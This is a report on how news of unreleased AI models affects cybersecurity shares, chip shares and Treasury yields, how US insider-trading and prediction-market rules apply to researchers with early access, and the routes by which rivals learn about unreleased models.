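Cybersecurity shares recovered quickly from the leak. The iShares cybersecurity fund fell about 4% on the news and had made up the loss by 3 April, according to TradingPedia's *UBS Flags Cybersecurity Pullback as Entry Point Despite AI Attack Fears* (2026).

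The leak had no visible lasting effect on most of these companies' share prices. Calculating from prices and percentage changes reported by Reuters and CRN, CrowdStrike closed at about $393 on 26 March, the day before investors could react to the leak, and at about $427 on 8 April, the day before the second Mythos sell-off. Over the same period, Palo Alto Networks rose from about $156 to $174 and SentinelOne rose by less than 1%, while Zscaler was still down 2% or 3%. Even after falling 7.5% on 9 April, CrowdStrike was trading slightly above its price before the leak. Some of the rebound was probably due to the wider market.

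The sector as a whole had a worse spring and then a very good summer. Privette (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Do Cyber Stocks Listen?*, tracked 13 listed cybersecurity companies against the S&P 500 from 2 January:

- At the end of March the group was down 19.8% and the index 4.8%.
- At its low point in April the group was down 25.6%.
- By 2 November the group was up 64.4% and the index 10.0%.

Privette holds the same number of shares in each company, so companies with higher share prices count for more. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks contributed 47.4 points of the gain. He warns that his charts show when announcements happened but don't prove that they caused anything. Most of the loss by the end of March can't have come from the leak, because the February sell-off had already happened and the leak accounted for a day's fall of about 4%.

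By June, investors had come round to the view that Piper Sandler and Stephens took in March. CNA's *CrowdStrike shares fall as 'Mythos moment' fails to cheer investors* reports that they regarded models like Mythos as a reason for companies to spend more on security, and that CrowdStrike's shares had gained about 90% since its March results. Privette's explanation is that finding a flaw is the easy part, and companies still need help to approve, install and check the fix. An ordinary set of quarterly results then moved the price about as much as the leak had. The CNA story reports that the shares fell 8% on 4 June because the company's forecasts disappointed people who had expected even faster growth.

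### Partners and threatened companies

In all three episodes, the shares that moved belonged to companies whose products the new model or feature might replace. Reporters wrote little about the developers' partners. The main indexes, which are heavily weighted towards Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia, rose on 20 February and 9 April.

Joining Project Glasswing did not protect the share prices of companies that investors thought were under threat. CRN lists Amazon's cloud business, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks among the members. Shares in CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks fell on 9 April, although Palo Alto's chief executive had publicly welcomed the programme.

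News of an unreleased model is likely to have only a small effect on the share prices of the developer's large partners. Suppose a company worth $3 trillion owns a tenth of a developer worth $1 trillion, and news of an impressive model makes the developer 5% more valuable. The stake gains $5 billion, or about 0.17% of the owner's value, which is too little to notice on a normal trading day. The effect on a cybersecurity company could be much larger, because it may depend almost entirely on products that investors suddenly think a model could replace.

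Even the direction in which the large partners' shares would move is hard to predict, because these companies have ties to more than one developer or compete with the one they back. News of a stronger Claude would be good for Alphabet's stake in Anthropic but bad for its own Gemini models. Someone who secretly learned that the next Claude was excellent would therefore have no obvious trade to make in any of these partners' shares.

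Nvidia is the easiest partner to study because it sells chips to several developers at once, and it is the one for which there is a measurement. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), a larger study of bond yields, also examined Nvidia's share price around 30 dates on which developers released major models. The price mostly moved as it did around randomly chosen dates, apart from short stretches early in the period examined. The same was true of the S&P 500. This counts against a large effect, but it can't exclude a small one. Nvidia's shares can easily rise or fall by 15% in six weeks for other reasons, so a movement of 1% or 2% would be hard to detect in an average over 30 overlapping periods.

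Suppliers' shares sometimes move on AI news. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia fell about 17%, a week after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that it had apparently trained cheaply. Investors were reacting to information about how a published model was made. It seemed to have needed so little computing that they feared developers would need fewer chips. *The AI Safety Trade Has a Long Side* (Griffith, 2026) reports that on 14 September 2026 chip shares dropped, while CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Okta rose 3% to 6% before the market opened. Investors were responding to public warnings about AI safety, and no unreleased model had leaked.

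Developers' shares could prove more sensitive to such news than any partner's, but Anthropic's have traded only since November 2026, which is too short a time to judge.

### Government bond yields

Andrews and Farboodi's main result concerns US government bonds. They first circulated their paper in July 2025 and revised it in July 2026 with data up to the end of 2025. A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer gets by holding it until the government repays, and it falls when the bond's price rises. They chose bonds because a share price depends on both a company's expected profits and how much investors value money in the future. A government bond's payment is fixed, so a change in its price mostly reflects how much investors value future money. If investors think AI will transform the economy, bond prices ought to respond to AI news, even though the bonds have nothing to do with AI companies.

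The 30 dates run from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and cover major releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. On average, yields on Treasury bonds fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The raw averages are hard to interpret because releases crowd together, with 16 of the 30 dates in 2025 alone. Andrews and Farboodi therefore estimated

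Δ*y*ₜ = Σ_τ Σ_j α_j · 1{*t* = τ + *j*} + ε_t

where Δ*y*ₜ is the change in a yield on day *t*, τ runs over the release dates, and *j* counts trading days from 30 before a release to 30 after it. The expression 1{*t* = τ + *j*} equals 1 when day *t* falls *j* days from release τ and 0 otherwise, so α_j is the typical change in the yield *j* days from a release, and ε_t is everything else that happened that day. Adding up the α_j from the start of the window gives the total movement so far. They also ran the analysis with 15 days on either side.

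To see whether chance could produce such falls, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number per year, and repeated the calculation on each. With the 15-day window, at most 1% of the random sets produced falls as extreme as the real ones at maturities of five years or more. Correcting for testing many maturities at once raised the figure to 3.9%. With the 30-day window it was 13.2%, above the usual 5% threshold. A stricter check, which kept the release dates but shifted the series of yields backwards and forwards in time, gave 8% for the 15-day window and 15% for the 30-day window. So the evidence for a fall is decent for the shorter window (six weeks in total) and weak for the longer one (twelve weeks).

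They then divided the releases by how forecasts changed on Metaculus, a website where people predict when the first general AI system will arrive. The median predicted date moved closer around the time of 17 releases and further away around the time of 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17. This fits the idea that bond investors were responding to AI progress, and that yields didn't fall merely because of when the releases happened.

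Yields usually began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Andrews and Farboodi say this may not be surprising, because outside experts had early access to some models. For example, they note that a professor tried Google's Gemini Advanced, METR had GPT-4.5 early, and the American and British government institutes tested OpenAI's o1. Andrews and Farboodi started measuring yields well before each release, partly to capture information that had got out early.

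The paper doesn't claim that testers leaked and bond traders profited, and the dates fit that explanation badly. Apart from those testing GPT-5, outside testers with known start dates got their models less than two weeks before launch. The average fall in yields, which began 10 to 15 trading days (two to three weeks) before launch, would have started before they had anything to leak.

Yields could also fall before a release without any leak, because investors can anticipate it from developers' hints and press reports. Releases also overlap. OpenAI, xAI and Google launched GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro within a week of one another in November 2025, so the days before Gemini 3 Pro were also the days after GPT-5.1. The regression separates the two only if every release has the same effect, and Andrews and Farboodi accept that this is an imperfect fix. They also found no unusual trading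 volumes in Treasuries around the releases, though a few well-informed traders wouldn't noticeably change volumes in a market of that size.

The meaning of the fall in yields is disputed. In the simplest economic models, an investor who expects AI to make everyone richer has less reason to save, which should push yields up, but Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell. Taken literally, their basic model implies that each release lowered either expected yearly growth in consumption by about 0.05 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (a catastrophe or an end to scarcity) by about 0.1 percentage points. Over 30 releases, those changes would add up to very large ones, and Andrews and Farboodi say the model's assumptions are too restrictive to take at face value.

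They discuss other explanations in which good news about AI lowers yields without making anyone gloomier about growth:

- AI may enrich people who own shares while the people who buy safe bonds expect to do worse, so the latter save more.
- The gains may go to wealthy households, who save much of what they receive and put part of it into bonds.
- Faster growth may improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. The evidence for this is thinner, because the price of insurance against a US default barely changed around the releases.

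None of these readily explains why yields fell on good news but didn't rise on bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the "bad" releases weren't really bad news. The forecast probability of human-level AI arriving before 2040 also rose slightly around those releases.

A fall of 0.1 percentage points in yield raises the price of a ten-year bond that pays everything at the end by about 1%. A trader who knew only a model's launch date in advance could not have counted on that gain, because yields fell reliably only when the new model impressed forecasters. Ten-year yields often move by 0.05 percentage points in a day on news about inflation or jobs, so someone who learned of one release three weeks early could easily have bought bonds and lost money.

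## Insider-trading rules and trading on release information

A person who read Anthropic's draft announcement of Mythos before Fortune published its story could have bet against cybersecurity shares and made money the next day. US law lets people trade on things other investors don't know, but it forbids trading on material non-public information in breach of a duty of trust or confidence. An Anthropic employee, or an early-access customer who had signed a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), would probably have broken that rule by making the trade, while someone who stumbled on the draft in the unlocked data store and owed Anthropic no such duty probably would not have.

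The main US prohibition on insider trading is Rule 10b-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator. It bans fraud in the buying or selling of any security. Courts treat insider trading as fraud because the trader deceives someone who trusted them.

### When news of a model is material

The SEC's rulemaking release *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000) uses the Supreme Court's definition, under which information is material if a reasonable investor would very likely consider it important when deciding whether to buy or sell, because it significantly changes the "total mix" of what is known. Information is non-public until it has reached investors generally, so a file sitting unnoticed on an open server would probably still count as non-public.

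Companies had asked the SEC for a fixed list of what is material. The SEC refused, but named seven kinds of news that companies should check carefully, including earnings, mergers and "new products or discoveries". It added that some new products are clearly material and others are not.

Courts decide whether information about an uncertain event is material by weighing how likely the event is and how much it would matter, a test the Supreme Court adopted in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). A routine model upgrade is almost certain to come out, but investors already expect it, so learning its release date changes little. A model with a new kind of ability may be months from release or never go on sale, but news of it can still matter a great deal. The share-price falls after the Mythos leak are good evidence that the draft was material to companies such as CrowdStrike, even if some analysts were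 right that investors had misread it. It was probably not material to Alphabet or Amazon, whose stakes in Anthropic are small compared with their own value.

Bad news about an unreleased model may matter more than good news when the developer is publicly traded. On 2 October 2026, an investor filed a proposed class action against Alphabet in California. The investor alleges that chief executive Sundar Pichai made Gemini 3.5 Pro seem on track for a successful launch when training results were disappointing (Varona, 2026, *Alphabet Hit With Investor Suit Over Gemini Release Lag*). The allegations are unproven, and the suit concerns what Alphabet told investors, not whether anyone traded on secret information. But if the investor can show that the results were material, an Alphabet employee or outside tester who sold shares after seeing them would be at serious risk of insider-trading liability.

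### How an NDA creates a duty not to trade

Company insiders owe a duty to their own shareholders, and lawyers, bankers and accountants working for the company take on the same duty while the job lasts. Outside safety researchers mostly come under a different theory, misappropriation, in which the victim is whoever supplied the information. The Supreme Court accepted this theory in 1997 in *United States v. O'Hagan*. O'Hagan was a partner in a law firm whose client planned to buy the food company Pillsbury, and he made more than $4.3 million by buying Pillsbury shares and options before the bid. He owed no duty to Pillsbury's shareholders, but he had deceived his firm and its client.

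Under the SEC's Rule 10b5-2, adopted in 2000, a person owes a duty of trust or confidence in at least three situations:

- The person has agreed to keep the information in confidence.
- The two people have a history of sharing confidences, so that the recipient should know the speaker expects secrecy.
- The information came from a spouse, parent, child or sibling, unless the recipient can show that no such expectation existed.

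Signing an NDA creates a duty of confidence, because the signer agrees to keep the information confidential. Under the SEC's Rule 10b5-1, a person who trades while aware of material nonpublic information trades "on the basis of" it. A researcher who sold shares while aware of such information about an unreleased model therefore could not defend the sale by arguing that he had wanted to sell anyway. He would need one of the rule's defences, such as a trading plan made before he learned of the model.

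A promise of secrecy may not be enough by itself to bar someone from trading. In 2004 the investor Mark Cuban sold his shares in the search company Mamma.com after its chief executive told him in confidence about a coming share issue. The SEC sued, but a federal judge in Texas dismissed the case in 2009, ruling that Cuban had at most promised to keep the news secret and had not agreed to refrain from trading. An appeals court revived the case in 2010 without settling the legal point, and a jury cleared Cuban in 2013. A developer can avoid this uncertainty by adding a sentence to the NDA that forbids trading.

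### Trading in a different company's shares

Until Anthropic listed, people with advance knowledge of Claude could use it on a stock exchange only by trading other companies' shares. The leading case on this kind of trading is *SEC v. Panuwat*.

In August 2016 Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the drug company Medivation, learned that Pfizer was about to buy it. Within minutes he bought options on the shares of Incyte, another cancer-drug company, which had no part in the deal. Lawyers call this shadow trading. Investors who saw Medivation sell at a high price could guess that a similar company might be next, and Incyte's shares rose on the announcement.

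The SEC sued Panuwat in 2021 and won a jury verdict in April 2024. That September, the judge fined him three times his profits and permanently barred him from serving as an officer or director of a public company, according to Baker and Erroll's *Shadow Trading Conviction Draws Maximum Penalty* (2024). Law360's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Panuwat* puts the fine at about $321,000 and the profits at roughly $107,000.

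The court had to find that news about Medivation was material to Incyte. The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider “Shadow” Theory of Insider Trading* quotes its reasoning that the two companies were connected within a niche part of the drug business. Anthropic and CrowdStrike are connected differently, because they sell different things and investors feared that one would replace the other. But the price movement in March was clear enough that a court would probably find a connection.

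To be liable, Panuwat also had to owe Medivation a duty that covered trading in Incyte's shares. According to the law firm Proskauer, the SEC based this duty on Medivation's insider-trading policy, a confidentiality agreement in which Panuwat promised not to use Medivation's information for personal benefit, and the general duty of an employee trusted with secrets. The policy barred trading in "another publicly traded company", then mentioned collaborators, customers, partners, suppliers and competitors. Panuwat argued that Incyte was none of these.

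The outcome is still in doubt. The Ninth Circuit appeals court heard the case on 11 June 2026. *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026), by the law firm Akin, reports that one of the three judges called the SEC's reading of the policy a "stretch", while another doubted some of Panuwat's arguments. Akin thought a new trial was the most Panuwat could hope for. If the verdict stands, the Ninth Circuit will be the first federal appeals court to accept shadow trading as an offence. Its rulings bind the federal courts in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters.

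A researcher's exposure would then depend a good deal on how the policy is worded. Medivation's wording would clearly cover trades in CrowdStrike shares, because CrowdStrike is an Anthropic partner in Project Glasswing. It might not cover trades in a security company with no ties to Anthropic, although that company's shares could fall just as far. A clause that forbids any personal use of the information is much harder to get around.

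### Regulation FD and which developers are listed

Listed companies have a further worry. If they tell an outsider something material, they may have to tell everybody. Regulation FD, for "fair disclosure", dates from the same SEC release. At the time companies often gave favoured analysts early warning of their earnings, and the analysts' clients traded before the public knew. The rule applies when a company, or a person acting for it, gives material non-public information to certain kinds of outsider. The eCFR's *General rule regarding selective disclosure*, the current text, lists four:

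- brokers, dealers and people associated with them;
- investment advisers and large institutional fund managers;
- investment companies and hedge funds;
- holders of the company's securities, where it is reasonably foreseeable that they will trade on the information.

If the disclosure was deliberate, the company must publish the information simultaneously. If it was unintentional, the company must publish the information within 24 hours of a senior official learning of the disclosure, or by the time the New York Stock Exchange next opens, whichever is later. An executive who described an unreleased model to a fund manager over dinner could therefore force the company to announce it the next day.

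Regulation FD covers only statements by senior officials and by staff who regularly deal with investors. An employee who leaks information in breach of duty isn't acting for the company, so the company hasn't violated the rule.

Safety researchers generally don't fall into any of the four groups. A researcher who owned shares in the developer might fall into the last, but Regulation FD exempts disclosure to anyone who expressly agrees to keep the information confidential. The SEC explained that companies may share material information for legitimate business purposes with outsiders who have a duty of confidentiality, because insider-trading law covers those outsiders if they misuse it. A listed developer can therefore give researchers an unreleased model under an NDA without having to announce it, and Regulation FD is a reason to have them sign the NDA before the first briefing.

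How much of this applies to a developer depends on whether it is listed. Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have been listed for many years. Microsoft and Amazon make their own models and also back other developers. Anthropic listed in November 2026, and OpenAI plans to list in 2027. Regulation FD doesn't apply to foreign private issuers, which include many overseas companies whose shares trade in New York.

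Listing changes three things for Anthropic:

- Regulation FD now applies to what its executives tell investors.
- Investors can sue over statements about future models, as one is suing Alphabet.
- A person with inside knowledge can now trade in Anthropic's own shares, where it is easier to guess the effect of good or bad news than it was to guess which cybersecurity company would suffer.

Rule 10b-5 covers any security, so people who trade private shares can commit insider trading. The rule applied to Anthropic's shares when the company was private, and it applies to OpenAI's now.

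### Bets on when a model will appear

The only known trading on AI developers' secrets took place on prediction markets, outside the stock market. Prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi sell contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 35 cents implies a probability of about 35%. People can bet on the day a model will launch, so a trader who knows the date doesn't need to predict how the launch will affect share prices.

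In February 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee after investigating their activity on prediction markets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes Fidji Simo's message to staff, which said the person had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades, so the dismissal does not show whether the information concerned a model or how much the person made.

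Wired also published an analysis by Unusual Whales, a financial data company. As quoted in Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading*, the company flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets (anonymous accounts that hold traders' cryptocurrency) as suspected insider trades around OpenAI events since March 2023, or about two positions a month. Unusual Whales looked at each wallet's age and trading history and at how much money was at stake.

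A flagged wallet is weak evidence that its owner had inside information. ACDC's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk*, which looks mostly at other kinds of event, flags wallets that bet on few topics and win more than 75% of their longshots, meaning bets of over $2,500 at 35 cents or less. Someone with no inside knowledge who bets at 35 cents will win two out of two about 12% of the time and four out of four about 1.5% of the time. With thousands of wallets in the market, many will win this way by luck. Other traders copy bets that look informed. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket Military Trades May Be Broadcasting Insider Signals to Bots and Whales* reports that a well-timed bet on American strikes against Iran in June 2025 drew copycat wagers of $200,000 and $100,000. One person can also open many wallets, so 60 wallets may belong to far fewer than 60 people.

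News reports can also explain well-timed bets. Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* describes a handful of accounts that bet OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December 2025. GPT-5.2 came out two days before that deadline, and four of the accounts together made more than $13,000. But The Verge had already reported that a launch was planned for 9 December, so anyone who believed the report could have placed the same bets.

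Insiders very probably bet on AI launches, given the dismissal and the repeated clusters of new wallets. Nothing published shows how many do, or whether they are staff, contractors, customers or their friends. No report of this trading identifies an outside safety researcher as one of the bettors.

### Which rules apply to prediction markets

Prediction markets mostly come under commodities law, which the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) enforces. Its Rule 180.1 resembles the SEC's Rule 10b-5 and prohibits fraud in connection with commodity contracts and swaps.

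Prosecutors are now testing how far the rule extends. On 27 May 2026 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced that it had charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering (*Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). The CFTC sued him the same day. Prosecutors allege that between 15 October and 4 December 2025 he risked about $2,754,092 on Polymarket using confidential Google data, and made about $1.2 million. The bets were on who would top Google's annual list of most-searched people. In September his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

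A Google spokesperson told the Associated Press that the tool Spagnuolo used was available to all employees (*Google Employee Charged with Stealing Search Data To Make $1.2 Million*, 2026). So Google had let its whole staff see material that prosecutors now describe as a valuable secret.

The law firm Sidley sees weak points in the government's case. Its *Prediction Market "Insider Trading" Revisited* (2026) explains that the CFTC has authority only if the contracts count as swaps, which is easier to argue when the event has wider financial consequences. In another Polymarket case, against a US soldier who allegedly made about $400,000 betting on the fall of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, prosecutors could point to oil prices. (His trial was due to start on 7 December 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Soldier claims military bets on secrets is common, US says*.) Google's search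 list, by contrast, mostly affects Google. Contracts on AI launches seem to lie between the two, since a few launches have moved other companies' shares but most haven't.

Wire fraud cases bear on the developers' commercial argument because prosecutors must show that the secret was a kind of property. In July 2025 another appeals court overturned the conviction of Nathaniel Chastain, a former executive of the digital-art marketplace OpenSea, who had bought items before the company featured them on its homepage. The court held that confidential business information counts as property only if it has independent economic value to the company and its misuse causes commercial harm. The list of featured items wasn't central enough to OpenSea's business to qualify.

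Sidley notes that the complaint against Spagnuolo seems written to pass this test. Prosecutors allege that the search list is worth more to Google if it stays secret until a coordinated announcement, which draws users and advertisers. A developer could argue the same about a model launch, and more strongly, since models are its main product. It would still have to show what it lost because someone knew the date. That could be hard to prove if the model was widely expected and the date leaked only a few days early.

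### The doctor who told a hedge fund

The best-known case of an outside safety reviewer selling what he knew is from medicine. Sidney Gilman, a neurologist at the University of Michigan, chaired the committee that monitored patients' safety in a trial of bapineuzumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Elan and Wyeth were developing. He had promised Elan confidentiality, but he also earned about $1,000 an hour through an expert network, a firm that sells investors conversations with specialists. He met Mathew Martoma, a portfolio manager at SAC Capital's hedge fund affiliate CR Intrinsic, through the network.

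According to the SEC's complaint of 20 November 2012, Gilman gave Martoma confidential safety data while the trial was running. In July 2008 he passed on the main results, shortly before their public presentation on 29 July. CR Intrinsic and its affiliates sold more than $960 million of Elan and Wyeth securities in just over a week. The SEC put the profits and avoided losses at about $276 million.

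Gilman agreed to pay the SEC more than $234,000, and in return for his cooperation, prosecutors agreed not to charge him. CR Intrinsic settled for more than $600 million in March 2013. A jury convicted Martoma in February 2014, and the judge sentenced him to nine years in prison.

Gilman's case shows that an independent reviewer with a fine reputation and a signed promise can still leak, and that the person who pays for the leak may gain a thousand times what the leaker does. But the conditions were unusual. Elan's value depended heavily on one drug, and its shares fell by about 42% once the results were public. Few findings about an AI model would do that to any listed company. Gilman was also paid to speak with investors by phone month after month. Drug companies kept using outside safety committees after the case, and these remain a normal part of large trials.

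In a smaller, more recent case, a KPMG employee reportedly faced charges over Polymarket bets on companies the firm audits (Tupikova, *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients*, September 2026). Auditors routinely see their clients' results before shareholders do.

### Refusing access or restricting trades

Companies, regulators and trading platforms already use several measures against this kind of trading:

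- **Bans on personal use.** OpenAI's policies forbid staff to use its confidential information for personal gain, and name prediction markets. Sidley warns that many companies' policies still mention only listed shares. Akin, in Mondaq's *DOJ And CFTC Bring New Insider Trading Cases In Prediction Markets* (2026), advises private companies to review their rules as well.
- **Limits on trading.** Banks and law firms keep lists of companies whose shares staff may not trade, and many listed companies require approval for each trade or close the trading window before results.
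- **Disclosure of holdings.** Experts who advise the US Food and Drug Administration on new drugs must declare their financial interests. Auditors may not own shares in the companies they audit.
- **Lists of people with access.** European law requires listed companies to record who has inside information and when they received it, which gives investigators somewhere to start.
- **Checks by the platforms.** Kalshi suspended an editor who worked for the YouTube star MrBeast and reported him to regulators after he traded about $4,000 on the streamer's videos, according to GBH (2026). Polymarket has rewritten its rules to bar trading on confidential information. In June 2026 a leading platform said it would make some users verify their employer before they could trade in riskier markets.

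The platforms' checks are new, and the platforms have mixed incentives to make them work. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* points out that prediction markets had courted people with inside information, on the theory that their bets make prices more accurate.

These measures work mostly after someone has traded, which is the argument for refusing researchers access altogether. An NDA can't stop someone from opening an anonymous wallet, and a bet of a few thousand dollars may never attract attention. But the same argument applies to engineers, bankers and early-access customers. Developers give them unreleased models or news about those models, and rely on contracts and the threat of prosecution. A small bet also mainly harms whoever took the other side of it, and hardly affects the developer unless other traders take it as a sign that a launch is near.

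Market sensitivity therefore justifies restricting researchers' trading, but it is a poor reason to keep them out. The restrictions need to cover more than the developer's own shares, because Mythos moved the shares of companies that Anthropic didn't own and in some cases had no dealings with. A workable rule would forbid trading individual technology shares, options on them and any bet on AI events, but allow broad index funds. It would also forbid paid consulting for investors, which was how Gilman met Martoma. Most of the ban could end when the model is released, or when the developer announces that it won't be. If the developer keeps a model secret indefinitely, the researcher may have to stay out of those shares for years, and should know that before signing.

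## How rivals learn about unreleased models by other routes

A leak from an outside researcher does extra harm only if rivals wouldn't soon have learned the same thing elsewhere. Rivals can read the newspapers, hire each other's staff, try anonymous models on public leaderboards and follow developers' announcements. Most of these sources reveal that a model exists and roughly when it will be released, but fewer reveal what it can do, which is what a rival would most want to know.

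### Press leaks

Reporters have described some models months before release. On 22 November 2023 Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported on an OpenAI project called Q*, which could solve school-level mathematics problems. On 12 July 2024 Reuters described the project again, under the code name Strawberry, based on an internal OpenAI document. The aim was a model that could plan ahead and do research on the internet by itself. OpenAI released the first product of this work, o1-preview, two months later.

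On 27 August 2024, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI had shown Strawberry to American national security officials and was using it to produce training data for a larger model called Orion. Rivals who read the article learned that Orion existed and how OpenAI was using one unreleased model to build another. Orion came out six months later as GPT-4.5.

Leaked dates are less reliable. On 24 October 2024 The Verge reported that OpenAI planned to launch Orion by December. Altman publicly called the story fake news, and the model appeared at the end of February 2025. A rival that had rushed out a product to compete with a December launch would have wasted the effort.

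### Developers' own errors

The best-known case is the Mythos draft that Anthropic left in an open data store. Within a week, Anthropic also accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, which included references to unreleased features.

Accidental leaks can also give rivals access to the models themselves. Delaney and Acharya report that in July 2025 a staff member at the US Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked a key to at least 52 internal models at xAI, then a separate company and now SpaceX's AI division. A competitor that found the key in time could have tested the models' capabilities itself.

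### Staff who change employer

California doesn't enforce most non-compete agreements, so an engineer can leave one developer and immediately start at another. Trade-secret law forbids taking documents or passing on secrets, but the engineer still remembers which projects worked.

On 30 June 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced eleven hires for a new AI group, most of them from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Several had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models. OpenAI launched GPT-5 less than six weeks later, and some of the recruits very probably knew beforehand what it could do.

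Companies have sued departing employees they suspected of taking files. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, alleging that he had copied confidential material. The suit mainly concerns how xAI builds its models, and the allegations are unproven. Suits over a remembered launch date or test score are much harder to find, probably because such a claim would be hard to prove and the information would be out of date before a judge heard the case.

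Google DeepMind has used non-competes in Britain, where courts will enforce some of them. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some DeepMind staff had to wait up to a year, with pay, before joining a competitor. A year is long compared with any launch schedule, which suggests that DeepMind mostly wants to protect methods and research plans.

### Contractors, suppliers and cloud partners

Scale AI supplies developers with people who write and grade training examples, and its customers often shared prototypes with these workers. In June 2025 Meta agreed to buy 49% of Scale. Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to cut ties, because Meta's competitors feared that Scale could expose their research priorities and plans. Google planned this even though nobody had shown that Meta received anything, which is good evidence that developers take the risk of leaks through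 a supplier seriously when a rival owns a large share of it.

Cloud companies learn about launches in advance because they have to prepare the servers. The Verge's Orion story said Microsoft engineers were getting ready to host the model. In February 2025 The Verge reported that Microsoft was preparing for GPT-4.5 as early as the following week and for GPT-5 as early as late May. GPT-4.5 came out on schedule, and GPT-5 came out ten weeks after the date given.

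On the day GPT-5 launched, GitHub published a post describing the model's four versions some hours before OpenAI did, then took it down. GitHub is owned by Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models and develops its own. A few hours' notice is almost useless to a competitor, but GitHub's staff must have had the details earlier in order to write the post.

### Early-access customers

Anthropic told Nolan that testing models with a small group of early-access customers was standard industry practice. The files in the open data store also described a two-day retreat in the English countryside, where the chief executives of large European companies would try unreleased Claude capabilities. Anthropic said the event was one of a series it had held over the past year.

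Some of these customers have close ties to competitors. Anthropic's announcement of Claude 4 in May 2025 quoted praise from companies that had tried the models before their public release, including GitHub, a subsidiary of OpenAI's largest investor.

A rival can also buy a customer. In June 2025, Anthropic sharply reduced access to Claude for Windsurf, which makes a coding tool, after reports that OpenAI was going to buy the company. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. The purchase later fell through. Anthropic kept its early-access programme for other customers.

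### Anonymous testing in public

On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, visitors type a question and vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers. Developers can enter unreleased models under invented names. In late April 2024 visitors noticed a strong model called gpt2-chatbot, and two similar ones followed in May. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May, it confirmed that one of the later entries had been a version of that model.

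In April 2025, OpenAI offered a model called Quasar Alpha on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models, for about eleven days before releasing it as GPT-4.1. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 private versions that Meta tested on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard before it launched Llama 4.

Anyone can use the sites where developers test unreleased models anonymously, so a competitor's staff can ask their own questions and score the answers. They may not know who made a model, but its style and small quirks usually give them a good idea. Anonymous testing therefore reveals capability, the most useful kind of information. Developers evidently think the feedback is worth a week or two of exposure, at least for a routine upgrade.

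### Announcements by the developers

Developers also announce results from models they aren't ready to sell. On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Altman wrote that the company would not release anything so good at mathematics for many months. Two days later Google DeepMind announced the same score for a version of Gemini. Google can't have copied the result in two days. It had reached the result independently, so OpenAI's announcement revealed less to rivals than it seemed to.

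On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "critical" level of its safety framework for cyber abilities. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stronger controls. Competitors could learn the model's name, an indication of its cyber abilities and a problem inside the company from OpenAI's notice, 27 days before the release began on 3 September.

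In October 2026 OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which presented 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released, many with proofs that a computer can check. The Next Web reported OpenAI's warning that the results without such proofs could contain errors. A competitor could use the manuscripts to judge the model's mathematical ability, and they are much better evidence than a press rumour.

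Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that Anthropic also published detailed test scores for Mythos before releasing it, and said that staff who used the model were on average four times as productive. The productivity figure concerns internal use, which a rival would otherwise find hard to learn about.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues want developers to publish more, but they accept that some disclosures would help competitors. The share of computing power a company gives to its internal models could reveal its research plans, including a new training run long before the model is ready. They propose giving such details to auditors and regulators first, then publishing them after a short delay or only as a summary.

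### How much warning the public had

The table gives dates for ten OpenAI and Anthropic models, and includes only models with a datable report or announcement before release. Models that appeared without warning are missing, so the gaps are probably longer than in a random sample. Leaks that never became public are also missing, and they would mean some rivals knew even earlier. "By" marks a date when the public certainly knew, although there may have been earlier reports.

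| Model | First public report | Official announcement | Release | Days from report to announcement | Days from announcement to release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 28 April 2024 (anonymous test) | 13 May 2024 | 13 May 2024 | about 15 | 0 |
| o1-preview | 12 July 2024 (press, as Strawberry) | 12 September 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 62 | 0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 August 2024 (press, as Orion) | 12 February 2025 | 27 February 2025 | 169 | 15 |
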